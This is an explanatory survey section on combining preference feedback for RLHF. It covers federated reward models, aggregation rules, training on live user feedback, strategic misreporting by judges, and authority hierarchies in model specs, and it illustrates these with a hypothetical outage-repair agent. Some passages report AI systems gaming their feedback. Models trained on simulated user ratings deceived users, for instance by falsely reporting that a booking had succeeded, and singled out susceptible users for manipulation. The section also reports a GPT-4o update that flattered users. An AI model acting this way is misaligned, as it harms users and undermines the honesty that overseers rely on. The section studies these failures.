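Weighting by rating makes sense if each rating is a separate piece of evidence about the same question. But the platform may generate ratings automatically, and the server can't inspect the records to check how many there are. Weighting by organisation could let a company get ten votes by registering ten subsidiaries. It also gives a bank with 100 ratings the same influence as a platform that may serve hundreds of companies.

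To save bandwidth, a server often contacts only some of the organisations in each round, which also changes their weights. If it draws five of the ten at random and weights each by its number of ratings, the platform takes part in half the rounds. It has 96% of the weight in those rounds and none in the others, so its average weight is 48%.

### Averaging into one model

Averaging produces a single reward model, so its scores are still a vote, only with different weights. *FIRM* tries to settle part of the conflict earlier. In this method, by Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, organisations train copies of the AI model itself, and each one balances helpfulness against harmlessness before sending anything. For each objective $j$ it calculates $g_j$, the direction in which the weights should move. It then chooses shares $\lambda_j$ that add up to one and minimise

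$$\Big\|\sum_j \lambda_j g_j\Big\|^2 + \beta\,\|\lambda\|^2$$

The first term finds a direction that improves both objectives, if one exists. The second term, which has its own constant $\beta$, keeps the shares from fluctuating with chance variations in the data. Without it, those variations can make organisations diverge even when they want the same thing. Each organisation sends one set of weights, and the server averages them equally.

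The researchers tested this with eight simulated participants and a 1-billion-parameter model. The method scored about as well as, or better than, one in which the server chose the shares. It also kept improving on both objectives when half the participants used a different reward model for helpfulness. That is a mild disagreement, because the two models' scores probably agree far more often than a start-up and a bank do about permission.

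The shares also don't reflect what an organisation wants. If the two directions are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, the first term alone gives the shorter one a 90% share. An organisation that wants a particular balance has to state it. *FIRM* allows this, but the server then averages the result with everyone else's.

### Combining scores by mean, minimum or adaptive weights

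When organisations return scores, the developer can choose the rule that combines them. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared the mean, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that favours groups with low past scores. If $h_g$ is the running average of group $g$'s past scores and $r_g$ is its score for the current response, the adaptive rule calculates

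$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}}, \qquad R = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of groups and $T$ is 0.1. With past averages of 0.8 for start-ups and 0.6 for banks, the weights are 12% and 88%. Once all the groups give nearly the same scores, the rule switches to the plain mean.

Suppose the platform and the nine banks each return a score for every option, using the earlier points divided by 3. The mean selects B, because nine of the ten scores come from banks. The minimum selects C. With the adaptive rule, training would move from C towards B until the platform's past average was about 0.15 below the banks'. The ideal agent would then choose C about 85% of the time and B the rest. But if the nine banks returned one joint score, all three rules would select C, so deciding what counts as a group can matter as much as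 choosing the rule.

The minimum is also stricter than max-min training, because it takes the lowest score for each response instead of comparing the groups' averages. In an incident where nobody can undo any change, the minimum always selects D (hand over instructions) instead of tossing a coin between A and B, because A and B each get a zero from someone.

In the 2025 evaluation, the groups were countries in a public survey by the Pew Research Center, with 2,554 multiple-choice questions. No country's residents scored any responses. A model trained to predict each country's answers supplied the scores, and Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, learned to predict how a typical group would answer. When Gemma estimated the share choosing each answer, the average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the mean, the minimum and the adaptive rule alike. When it ranked the answers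 and training used a score based on Borda, average agreement was 0.61 with the adaptive rule, 0.58 with the mean and 0.53 with the minimum. For the worst-served country, the figures were 0.45, 0.47 and 0.44, so the plain mean protected it best. (The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst country's score, but its table lists that figure as the average.)

The same researchers refined the adaptive rule in *APPA*. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tested it on three small models and added American demographic groups from another survey. Their headline result is a gain of up to 28% for the worst-served group compared with the mean. It comes from Gemma's rankings of answers for different countries, shown here beside a less favourable case:

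| Combination rule | Countries, Gemma: average | Countries, Gemma: worst group | US groups, Llama: average | US groups, Llama: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.461 | 0.434 | 0.364 | 0.231 |
| Mean | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.270 |
| Minimum | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| Adaptive | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.499 | 0.285 |

Training on the mean had left the worst-served country worse off than it was under the original model. Adaptive weights improved that country's result by about 6% over the original model. For Llama and the American groups, using the minimum gave the worst-off group a slightly better result but lowered the average. In another test, with the smallest model, using the minimum gave the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780.

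Adaptive weights seem a sensible compromise on these surveys, but the surveys are an easy case because one set of estimated shares can fit several countries fairly well, whereas the agent either waits for the bank's approval or doesn't. Both papers also measure fairness by how similar the groups' scores are, so D would count as perfectly fair although everyone ranks it third. Real organisations could also exploit the rule. A bank that reported low scores for everything except B would get more weight over time, and the server couldn't check those scores against the bank's records.

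### Grouping similar organisations

A developer can train one evaluator for each group of similar organisations instead of merging all the feedback at once. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FedBiscuit. The server keeps several selectors, which are models that pick the better of two responses. Each organisation tests all the selectors on its own data and joins the group for the one that best predicts its choices, so the server doesn't need to be told what kind of organisation it is. The members of each group then train their selector by federated averaging, and the organisations choose again at regular intervals.

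This could give the start-up platform one selector and the banks another. But the conflict returns when FedBiscuit combines each selector's votes into a single set of labels, which it uses to train one AI model.

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) proposes a different arrangement for models that handle images and text. Each client keeps its own reward model and helps train a shared router, which selects the most relevant reward model for each response. The router learns to identify which client an example came from by its text and images. This should work well when clients do different kinds of work. But if a bank and a start-up send identical requests and compare identical responses, the router has no way to tell which client an example came from.

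### A shared start, then separate reward models

The fourth design trains one model together and then lets each organisation adjust its own copy. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether this can work when clients give opposite labels to the same pair of responses. They simulated 40 clients in four groups, which differed in whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level explanations and whether they preferred humour. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses. They also used 34 annotators' real judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, treating each annotator as a client.

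The paper's own method, FedGD, first groups clients much as FedBiscuit does, but uses the groups only to balance the training of one shared model. It samples clients so that each group takes part equally. When averaging, it weights clients within a group by how much data they have, and weights the groups equally. Each client then adjusts a copy of the shared model on its own data. The table gives accuracy in predicting clients' choices. The unequal version had 15 clients in each of the two elementary groups and five in each of the two PhD-level groups.

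| Starting model | Equal groups: before adjustment | Equal groups: after 10 steps | Unequal groups: after 10 steps | Reddit annotators: after 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared training | 49.2% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.6% |
| One model trained on pooled data | 51.8% | 53.7% | 56.9% | 61.0% |
| One model per true group | 92.1% | 92.2% | 91.7% | – |
| FedBiscuit's selectors | 68.8% | 66.9% | 77.9% | 57.1% |
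| Federated averaging | 50.4% | 92.5% | 90.6% | 63.0% |
| FedGD | 49.2% | 94.6% | 92.4% | 64.4% |

Federated averaging performed no better than guessing at first but overtook the models built for each true group within ten steps. Kim and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between learning how the responses differ and learning which one a client prefers. Clients agree on how the responses differ, so averaging reinforces what they learn about this. Their opposite preferences cancel, which leaves the scores close together and easy to move either way. For the repair agent, the shared model might learn to recognise whether a plan waits for approval, and each organisation would then determine whether waiting raises or lowers the plan's score.

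Unequal groups disturb the cancellation. In a shorter run of 200 rounds, plain averaging favoured the majority, and the pairs it got wrong had an average score gap of 27, compared with 2.3 for equal groups. Ten steps corrected only 2% of those errors. Balanced sampling raised accuracy after ten steps from 61.8% to 92.4%. The table shows that doubling the number of rounds also fixed most of the problem, so balancing mainly saves time.

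The separate models for true groups did well, so FedBiscuit's weak results in this test probably come from grouping clients badly, not from using several models. Kim and colleagues had an interest in the comparison, and every figure comes from a single run. The evidence from real annotators is also weaker than the table suggests. With a larger model, Gemma, FedGD reached 72.4% and plain averaging 71.5%, a difference of about 15 answers out of 1,700. The benefit of joining at all is clearer, since across three models, annotators who used FedGD's shared starting point scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who trained alone.

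The near-random shared model would be a bad default for an organisation that hasn't adjusted its copy. In the simulation with equal groups, the model's accuracy before adjustment ranged from about 20% for one group to 80% for another. A bank that joined without feedback of its own would get an evaluator that might rate A higher only because of how the opposing feedback happened to cancel out. Separate evaluators also help only if the agent can tell its customers apart.

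*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by giving both the reward model and the AI model a short list of numbers describing the client, as in variational preference learning. When each client has little data, these lists easily become the same for every client. To counter this, each client compares its list with those of other clients and learns which ones resemble it, while the server sorts the clients into groups and makes the groups' lists more different from each other.

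They simulated the clients from Anthropic's public comparisons. Half the clients had only judgements of helpfulness and half had only judgements of harmlessness. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those of an untrained one. These are the win rates with a version of Gemma as more clients shared the same data:

| Method and measure | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
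| FedBiscuit, helpfulness | 51.7% | 46.2% | 43.4% |
| Koo and colleagues, helpfulness | 73.2% | 64.5% | 60.2% |
| FedBiscuit, harmlessness | 82.5% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Koo and colleagues, harmlessness | 96.3% | 95.1% | 92.5% |

The method also worked for clients it hadn't trained on. Their win rate for helpfulness was 63.2%, compared with 65.3% for the clients in training. But the researchers had set the number of groups to two, the correct number, and each simulated client wanted only one thing.

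### Small organisations and hidden subgroups

Koo and colleagues' helpfulness result fell by 13 percentage points as each client's data shrank, so the method only partly solves the problem of small clients. Kim and colleagues set aside 50 judgements per client for choosing among models and another 50 for testing, which would have left a bank with 100 ratings none for training.

A small organisation also struggles to find out whether joining helps. Yang and colleagues suggest that it should accept a shared item, such as a new rule for its agent, only if its measured success rate rises by at least $2e$, where

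$$e = \sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items on offer, $n$ is the number of the organisation's own test tasks, and $\eta$ is the highest chance of ending up worse off that it will accept. With one item and $\eta$ set at 5%, a bank with 100 test tasks would need a gain of 30 percentage points, and a bank with 10,000 would need 3. The formula is cautious because it makes few assumptions, but a bank with a handful of serious incidents a year is far short of even 100 test tasks.

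Federated training also hides disagreement inside an organisation. If engineers outvote compliance staff in a bank's comparisons, the server receives one update in favour of A, with no sign that it contradicts the bank's own rules. The start-up platform may likewise serve companies that handle payments and want B. The minimum and the adaptive rule can't protect these subgroups, because they don't have their own scores. Each organisation would have to settle such conflicts before sending its update, or report its subgroups separately.

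### What the updates reveal

An organisation that keeps its records on its own systems can still leak what is in them. Yang and colleagues cite attacks that recover training text from updates to a model's weights, and note that a shared rule can be a trade secret even if it contains no customer's data. In Koo and colleagues' method, the server passes each client's list of numbers on to other clients in the next round. The list is only 256 bytes, but it summarises the client's preferences, and with ten participants a competitor might guess whose it is. Returning scores is safer in some respects, though a developer that chooses which responses a bank must score could learn a lot about the bank's rules.

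One defence is secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to let the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. This works for plain averaging, but the minimum and the adaptive rule need each group's own score. A server that sees only the sum also can't detect a faulty or malicious contribution.

Differential privacy adds random noise to what an organisation sends. It guarantees that changing one record would make any given set of messages at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The noise distorts small organisations' feedback most, because they have fewer records to average it out. The guarantee protects individual records, but not the pattern they share. If all 100 of a bank's ratings oppose unapproved changes, the bank's position is still visible when any one of them is hidden.

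### Evidence from companies and from long tasks

None of the experiments above used feedback from competing companies. The Reddit annotators come closest, but they were individuals judging summaries, who had no confidential data to protect and would lose nothing if a rival's preference won. Yang and colleagues' main example is banks that verify customers' identities, but they report no trial with banks.

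Yang and colleagues found a similar gap for agents. Their literature search, which ran up to late September 2026, found methods for sharing agents' weights, memories, knowledge of tools and skills, but none that trains a shared evaluator of an agent's whole sequence of actions. The preference experiments here cover survey answers, summaries and chatbot responses, where a judge can see the entire result at once. In a long repair, the evaluator would have to decide which of perhaps fifty actions needed approval, often from a single verdict at the end.

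Yang and colleagues propose a simple first step. The developer writes several candidate scoring rules, such as one that rewards fast recovery and one that rewards asking before each change. Every organisation applies them to its own past repairs and returns, for each rule, the correlation between the rule's scores and how satisfactory the repairs turned out to be. The server adds up the correlations for each rule and keeps the rule with the highest total. Each organisation shares very little data, but every organisation has equal weight in the total, so nine banks would probably outvote the start-up platform.

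## Training on live feedback: who responds, and what the model learns from them

Paid annotators judge every response the developer assigns them, usually by comparing two answers under written guidelines, and they gain little from either answer winning. Users of a running product see one answer, judge it by whatever standard they like, and mostly don't react. They also have a reason to exaggerate, because they have to work with the resulting model. The outcome of training on live feedback can depend as much on who reacts as on how the developer combines the reactions.

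### Who reacts

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback. Those users often express extreme opinions. Frequent users also have more influence, because each session gives them another chance to react.

Response rates can differ between groups too. Suppose start-ups and banks use the repair agent equally often, but start-up engineers react to 3% of its repairs and bank engineers to 1%. Start-ups then supply 75% of the feedback, so A (act without asking) wins the pooled vote, although C (ask only before irreversible changes) would win if everyone reacted.

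A developer that knows how often each group uses the agent can correct for this by counting each bank's reaction three times. The correction fails if the bank engineers who react differ from those who stay silent, perhaps because only the annoyed ones react. It also can't recover the views of customers who have left. Suppose the agent does A, start-ups supply 70% of the feedback, and half the banks cancel their contracts. The start-ups' share of the feedback rises to 82%, which makes A look like the right choice.

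The design of the feedback button also matters, because it can replace Borda with a different voting rule. Suppose the split between start-ups and banks is the usual 60–40, and the agent tries each option equally often. If users send a heart only when the agent does what they like best, the rule becomes plurality. A gets 60% of the hearts, B (ask before every change) gets 40%, and C, the compromise, gets none, so a reward model that predicts hearts would never choose C, whatever the split. If users complain only when the agent does what they like least, the rule becomes anti-plurality. A and B get all the complaints, and C ties with D (hand over instructions) with none.

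Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found feedback tools in 32. Almost all of these asked about bad responses, but they asked about good ones less often or in less detail. The researchers also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. The users disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated the latest response or the whole feature, and some who had a serious problem skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. A bank whose agent had broken an approval rule would probably call its account manager, so its most important complaint might never reach the training data.

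### Business customers are mostly outside the pool

Many banks would be missing from the feedback simply because developers commonly train on data from individual accounts but leave out business customers' data unless those customers opt in.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, closely resembles the repair agent. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company has trained on data from individual plans since 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out. GitHub explained in a separate announcement that the data include thumbs ratings and the suggestions that users accepted or modified. Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and any enterprise-owned repository are exempt.

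OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or its API by default, but organisations can opt in to sharing feedback, test data or whole exchanges. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default for commercial products, except that the company may train on a person's chats and coding sessions if that person clicks thumbs up or thumbs down or reports a bug. On consumer plans, Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it.

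Such defaults can change the result. Suppose the agent carries out 60 repairs at start-ups and 40 at banks, and each usable repair yields one record. Half of the start-ups' repairs run on individual plans that permit training, and every bank has a business plan. All 30 usable records then come from start-ups, and A wins. C would win again only if the banks released more than 15 of their 40 repairs for training.

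The defaults exist because business customers want them, and a bank has good reasons to keep its incidents private. Live feedback will come mostly from consumers and individual programmers, so a developer has to make a deliberate effort to learn what banks want. It can do this by hiring annotators who have worked at a bank, or by writing a policy.

### Meta's predicted "Love" reactions

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on consumers' reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to messages from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. They chose it because its meaning was clear and because users who sent hearts were more likely to return in their second week. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart.

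The researchers collected a million examples, chosen so that 10% were messages with hearts. They trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. Every message without one counted as a zero, even if it had satisfied the user. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta observed when it tested each version on users.

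They next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used helpfulness and safety scores based on expert annotators' judgements, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
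|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. Farewells had received twice as many hearts as the average message, because people often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model tended to penalise justified refusals, and filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety score to counteract this. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

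Han and colleagues reasonably argue that expert annotators don't represent ordinary users. A fall in the annotators' score doesn't prove that users were worse off, but neither does a rise in hearts prove that most were better off. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people already sent the most hearts. Someone who wanted a spreadsheet formula would rarely send a heart, but used the same model. An engineer repairing a payment service might have to put up with a more cheerful agent because other people enjoy that at the end of a chat.

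### Corrections in users' own words

Users reveal much more in their next message than through feedback buttons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of these messages expressed praise, but 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some indication of what to change.

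One of the two versions of RLHI turns a user's comments on an unsatisfactory response into a comparison. A model rewrites the response using those comments, and training then favours the rewrite over the original. The model also receives a written summary of that user's preferences, so this is a form of conditioning. In a test where ten people judged 50 responses each, the trained model beat the original Llama model 72.6% of the time.

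Most of the improvement depended on filtering. When Jin and colleagues trained on unfiltered rewrites, scores rose by only 2.5 points on a test of how well responses suited individual users and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. After they used reward models to discard poor data, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. Such a filter can let the majority's preferences override the minority's again. Jin and colleagues count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as a kind of noise, and a reward model trained mostly on feedback from start-ups could score a bank's complaint about an unapproved repair that way.

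In the same experiments, training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. This is some evidence that developers may improve a model, as well as make it fairer, by limiting how much feedback they use from any one customer, so that heavy users don't dominate the data.

DRIFT trains a model on users' complaints, without needing praise or a reward model. Wang and colleagues used 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled for signs of satisfaction. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. DRIFT uses the response the user complained about as the rejected response. The current model, given the complaint, writes a replacement, which becomes the chosen response. The process then repeats with the updated model.

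One round of training on about 4,000 examples raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, from 55.1 to 58.4. Another method, which used responses that users had liked as training targets, lowered the score to 47.2 after one round and 44.0 after two. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of liked responses becomes outdated as the model improves.

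DRIFT doesn't check whether the replacement is better or whether other users would agree with the complaint. If a bank objects to A and a start-up objects to B, the bank's replacement may well be B and the start-up's A, which puts the original contradiction back into the training data.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used an AI model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who made the same request. The model judged that only 47.9% should. For example, a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe is useful feedback about that user but misleading about the others who asked for the recipe. A human checker agreed with 86% of the model's judgments in a sample.

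They then had two models, with and without seeing the feedback, revise 1,000 responses that had drawn feedback meant for everyone. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. An AI judge decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its decisions on these real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. The evidence is firmer for errors the researchers had planted, because the judge agreed well with people on those. Feedback raised Gemini's success rate on the planted errors from 86% to 96%.

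Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases where Gemini had resolved the complaint only with the help of feedback, and asked a stronger Gemini model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one just 34% of the time, and seemed to favour changes in style over substance. This is a problem for RLHI's rewriting method, which needs an automatic filter to get most of its gains. A filter with the same weakness would discard the feedback that the model was least able to work out without help. However, the study only revised individual responses and did not train a model on the feedback.

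### When users reward what harms them

Live feedback can fail even when users rate honestly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings, for instance by reporting that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

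In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful responses, while behaving normally with everyone else. Average ratings looked good, and a spot check could miss the problem, since a sample of 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. Extra safety training and AI judges that filtered the training data helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

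Here the minority votes for the responses that harm it, whereas the minority in the Pell Grant example would have voted differently from the majority and lost. Giving this minority's ratings more weight would make the problem worse. Max-min training wouldn't help either, because the harmed group seems to be the most satisfied.

A milder case occurred in a real product a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

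In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

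For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. The honest answer scores higher overall as long as the thumbs signal has less than a quarter of the total weight. Raising that weight above a quarter puts the flattering answer ahead, even though neither signal has changed.

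The model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it based on that result. But such trials measure success partly by thumbs ratings, which were also part of the training reward, so this trial was a poor check on whether the ratings were misleading. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release.

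The two accounts of this episode describe a bad balance between reward signals. People sometimes cite it as a failure of averaging, and OpenAI remarked that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users, but neither account contains evidence that the preferences of a majority overrode those of a minority. The same thing could have happened if every user had identical tastes and enjoyed a little flattery. The role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is also uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test of the update without them.

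Later theory supports the general mechanism. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes a proof by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that optimisation amplifies flattery if the reward model gives higher average scores to responses that endorse the user's stated belief. The paper adds that pooled statistics can hide this flattery. An agent that told start-ups that approvals waste time, and told banks that approvals are essential, would look balanced on average even though it never disagreed with anyone.

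### Exaggerated feedback

Customers who understand how the developer combines feedback may stop answering honestly. A single comparison doesn't record how strongly a customer feels, so a customer can't make its preference for A over C count double. But under Borda count, it can get a similar effect by lying about a different pair.

At the 60–40 split, C wins because both groups prefer it to D. Suppose the start-ups now claim to prefer D to C:

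| Average win rate | Everyone honest | Start-ups swap C and D | Both groups swap C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: act without asking | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: ask before every change | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: ask before irreversible changes | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| D: hand over instructions | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Highest score | C | A | D |

The start-ups get A, their first choice, if a little over a third of them understate their opinion of the compromise. A is the banks' last choice, so the banks can respond by understating their opinion of the compromise too. D then wins, which the banks prefer to A. As a result, the agent hands over written instructions during outages, although every customer would have preferred C.

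Repeated choices offer another way to exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge who picks A every time counts as having a stronger preference than one who picks it 70% of the time, so a judge with a mild preference can gain influence by always picking A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that this doesn't work if all judges are already completely consistent. In the setting it studies, RLHF then approaches a rule that decides each issue by a separate vote, and nobody can gain by lying. For the repair agent, the issues might be whether to ask before reversible changes and whether to ask before irreversible ones. With a 60–40 split in their favor, the start-ups would win both votes and the agent would do A, so the banks would lose even though the start-ups had nothing to gain by lying.

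Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that some such loss is unavoidable in general. A method is strategyproof if no judge can ever do better by misreporting. Neither max-min training nor maximising average satisfaction is strategyproof. When a method maximises average satisfaction, one dishonest judge can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

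They then show that any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best average satisfaction, where $k$ is the number of judges. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting that leaves only two kinds of method under which judges can't gain by lying. The method must either always follow the same judge, which works very badly if all the others want the opposite, or always choose between the same two responses, which works very badly if nobody values either.

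To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add the assumption that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour without affecting the others. Their method estimates the weight each judge gives each feature and takes the median across judges. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. The median is less sensitive to exaggeration than the average. If five customers' weights on speed are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3, and the last customer claims a weight of 100 instead, the median stays at 1 while the average rises from 0.2 to 19.6.

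The median also ignores strong preferences that are sincere. If three start-ups give speed a weight of 1 and two banks give it a weight of −10, the average is −3.4, but the median is 1 and the agent speeds up. The assumption is also doubtful for this agent, because waiting for more approvals makes it slower.

An and Du list other defences, including voting rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, models of how customers differ, and questions that allow more than a choice between two responses. Developers also have to guard against people who deliberately corrupt feedback. According to *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026), someone who controls which people judge which responses can steer a model even if the answers are honest.

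The median method's guarantee also needs a kind of data that live products rarely supply. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the average satisfaction it loses is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each judge, and $\kappa$ is larger when those comparisons cover the relevant behaviour poorly. More judges shrink the first term but enlarge the second, unless $n$ grows faster than the square of $k$. A developer could meet that condition with a small panel of paid annotators who each judge thousands of pairs. A chatbot with millions of users, most of whom never click anything, is about as far from it as possible.

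## Which party may settle which question

An authority rule gives each party the final say on certain questions and disregards its feedback on the others. For example, a bank decides whether the repair agent needs approval on the bank's own systems, but has no say over a start-up's. Voting rules, juries and federated training instead combine judgements from many customers. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both contain authority rules.

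### What each party controls

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the operator.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every rule and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. OpenAI calls this ordering the chain of command. Neither operators nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid things like helping to build a bomb. Everything else is a default. Operators and users can change some defaults, such as objectivity, only by explicit instruction. The model can also adjust others, such as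 tone, based on hints about what a person prefers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous one and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's guidance on side effects, once a hard rule, is now a default that an explicit instruction can override. Under the guidance, a model should minimise irreversible actions, avoid bad surprises and prefer reversible approaches, while balancing all this against finishing quickly. A start-up that wants the repair agent to do A (act without asking) can therefore say so. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. He also quotes a hard rule that the agent should treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that only suspects it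 is working on a disposable server should therefore act as if the server were live.

Anthropic's constitution has a similar structure. It describes three "principals" whom Claude helps: Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic can add guidelines on particular subjects, such as cybersecurity. It wants Claude to put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

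Operators can restrict and customise what Claude does for users, but they cannot remove some protections that the constitution gives users. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information. It should never deceive users in ways that could cause them real harm or that they would object to, and never manipulate them against their own interests, for instance by inventing urgency.

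Applied to the repair agent, rules like these would divide the questions roughly as follows:

| Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| May the agent tell an engineer that a failed repair worked? | The developer, which forbids it everywhere |
| Must it tell the engineer what it isn't allowed to do? | The developer, which requires it everywhere |
| Does it need approval to change the bank's systems? | The bank |
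| How long should the incident report be? | The engineer, unless the bank has set a length |

### How the rules sort feedback

Both documents mainly concern instructions that a model receives while it works. It is natural to extend them to sorting training feedback, because OpenAI treats training that teaches behaviour contradicting the Spec as a serious bug. For each feedback record, the developer would need to know whose product it came from, which question it is about, and whether that party may settle that question.

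Suppose a bank rejects a repair because the agent didn't ask first, while a start-up rewards an agent for making a repair immediately. Each operator's judgement is binding in its own product. If each feedback record also includes the operator's policy on approvals, the two judgements no longer contradict each other, because both favour following the operator's policy. The developer can then train the shared model to follow that policy without choosing between repairing immediately and asking before every change.

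Suppose an operator rewards the agent for telling users that a payment has gone through when it hasn't. In a pooled vote, enough of these records would train the agent to tell this lie routinely. An authority rule gives them no weight, however many there are. The developer may still want to keep them as a reason to investigate the operator.

The same approach applies to the bank whose engineers outvote its compliance staff. The engineers are users, so their comparisons can't override the bank's written policy, however many they send.

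The difference between explicit and implied preferences is also useful for live feedback. Under the October Spec, a user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear. If a developer applied this principle to training, they could let hearts and thumbs ratings influence the model's tone, but they couldn't use any number of ratings to justify a comforting falsehood. This is hard to enforce because a single thumbs-up rates tone and content together.

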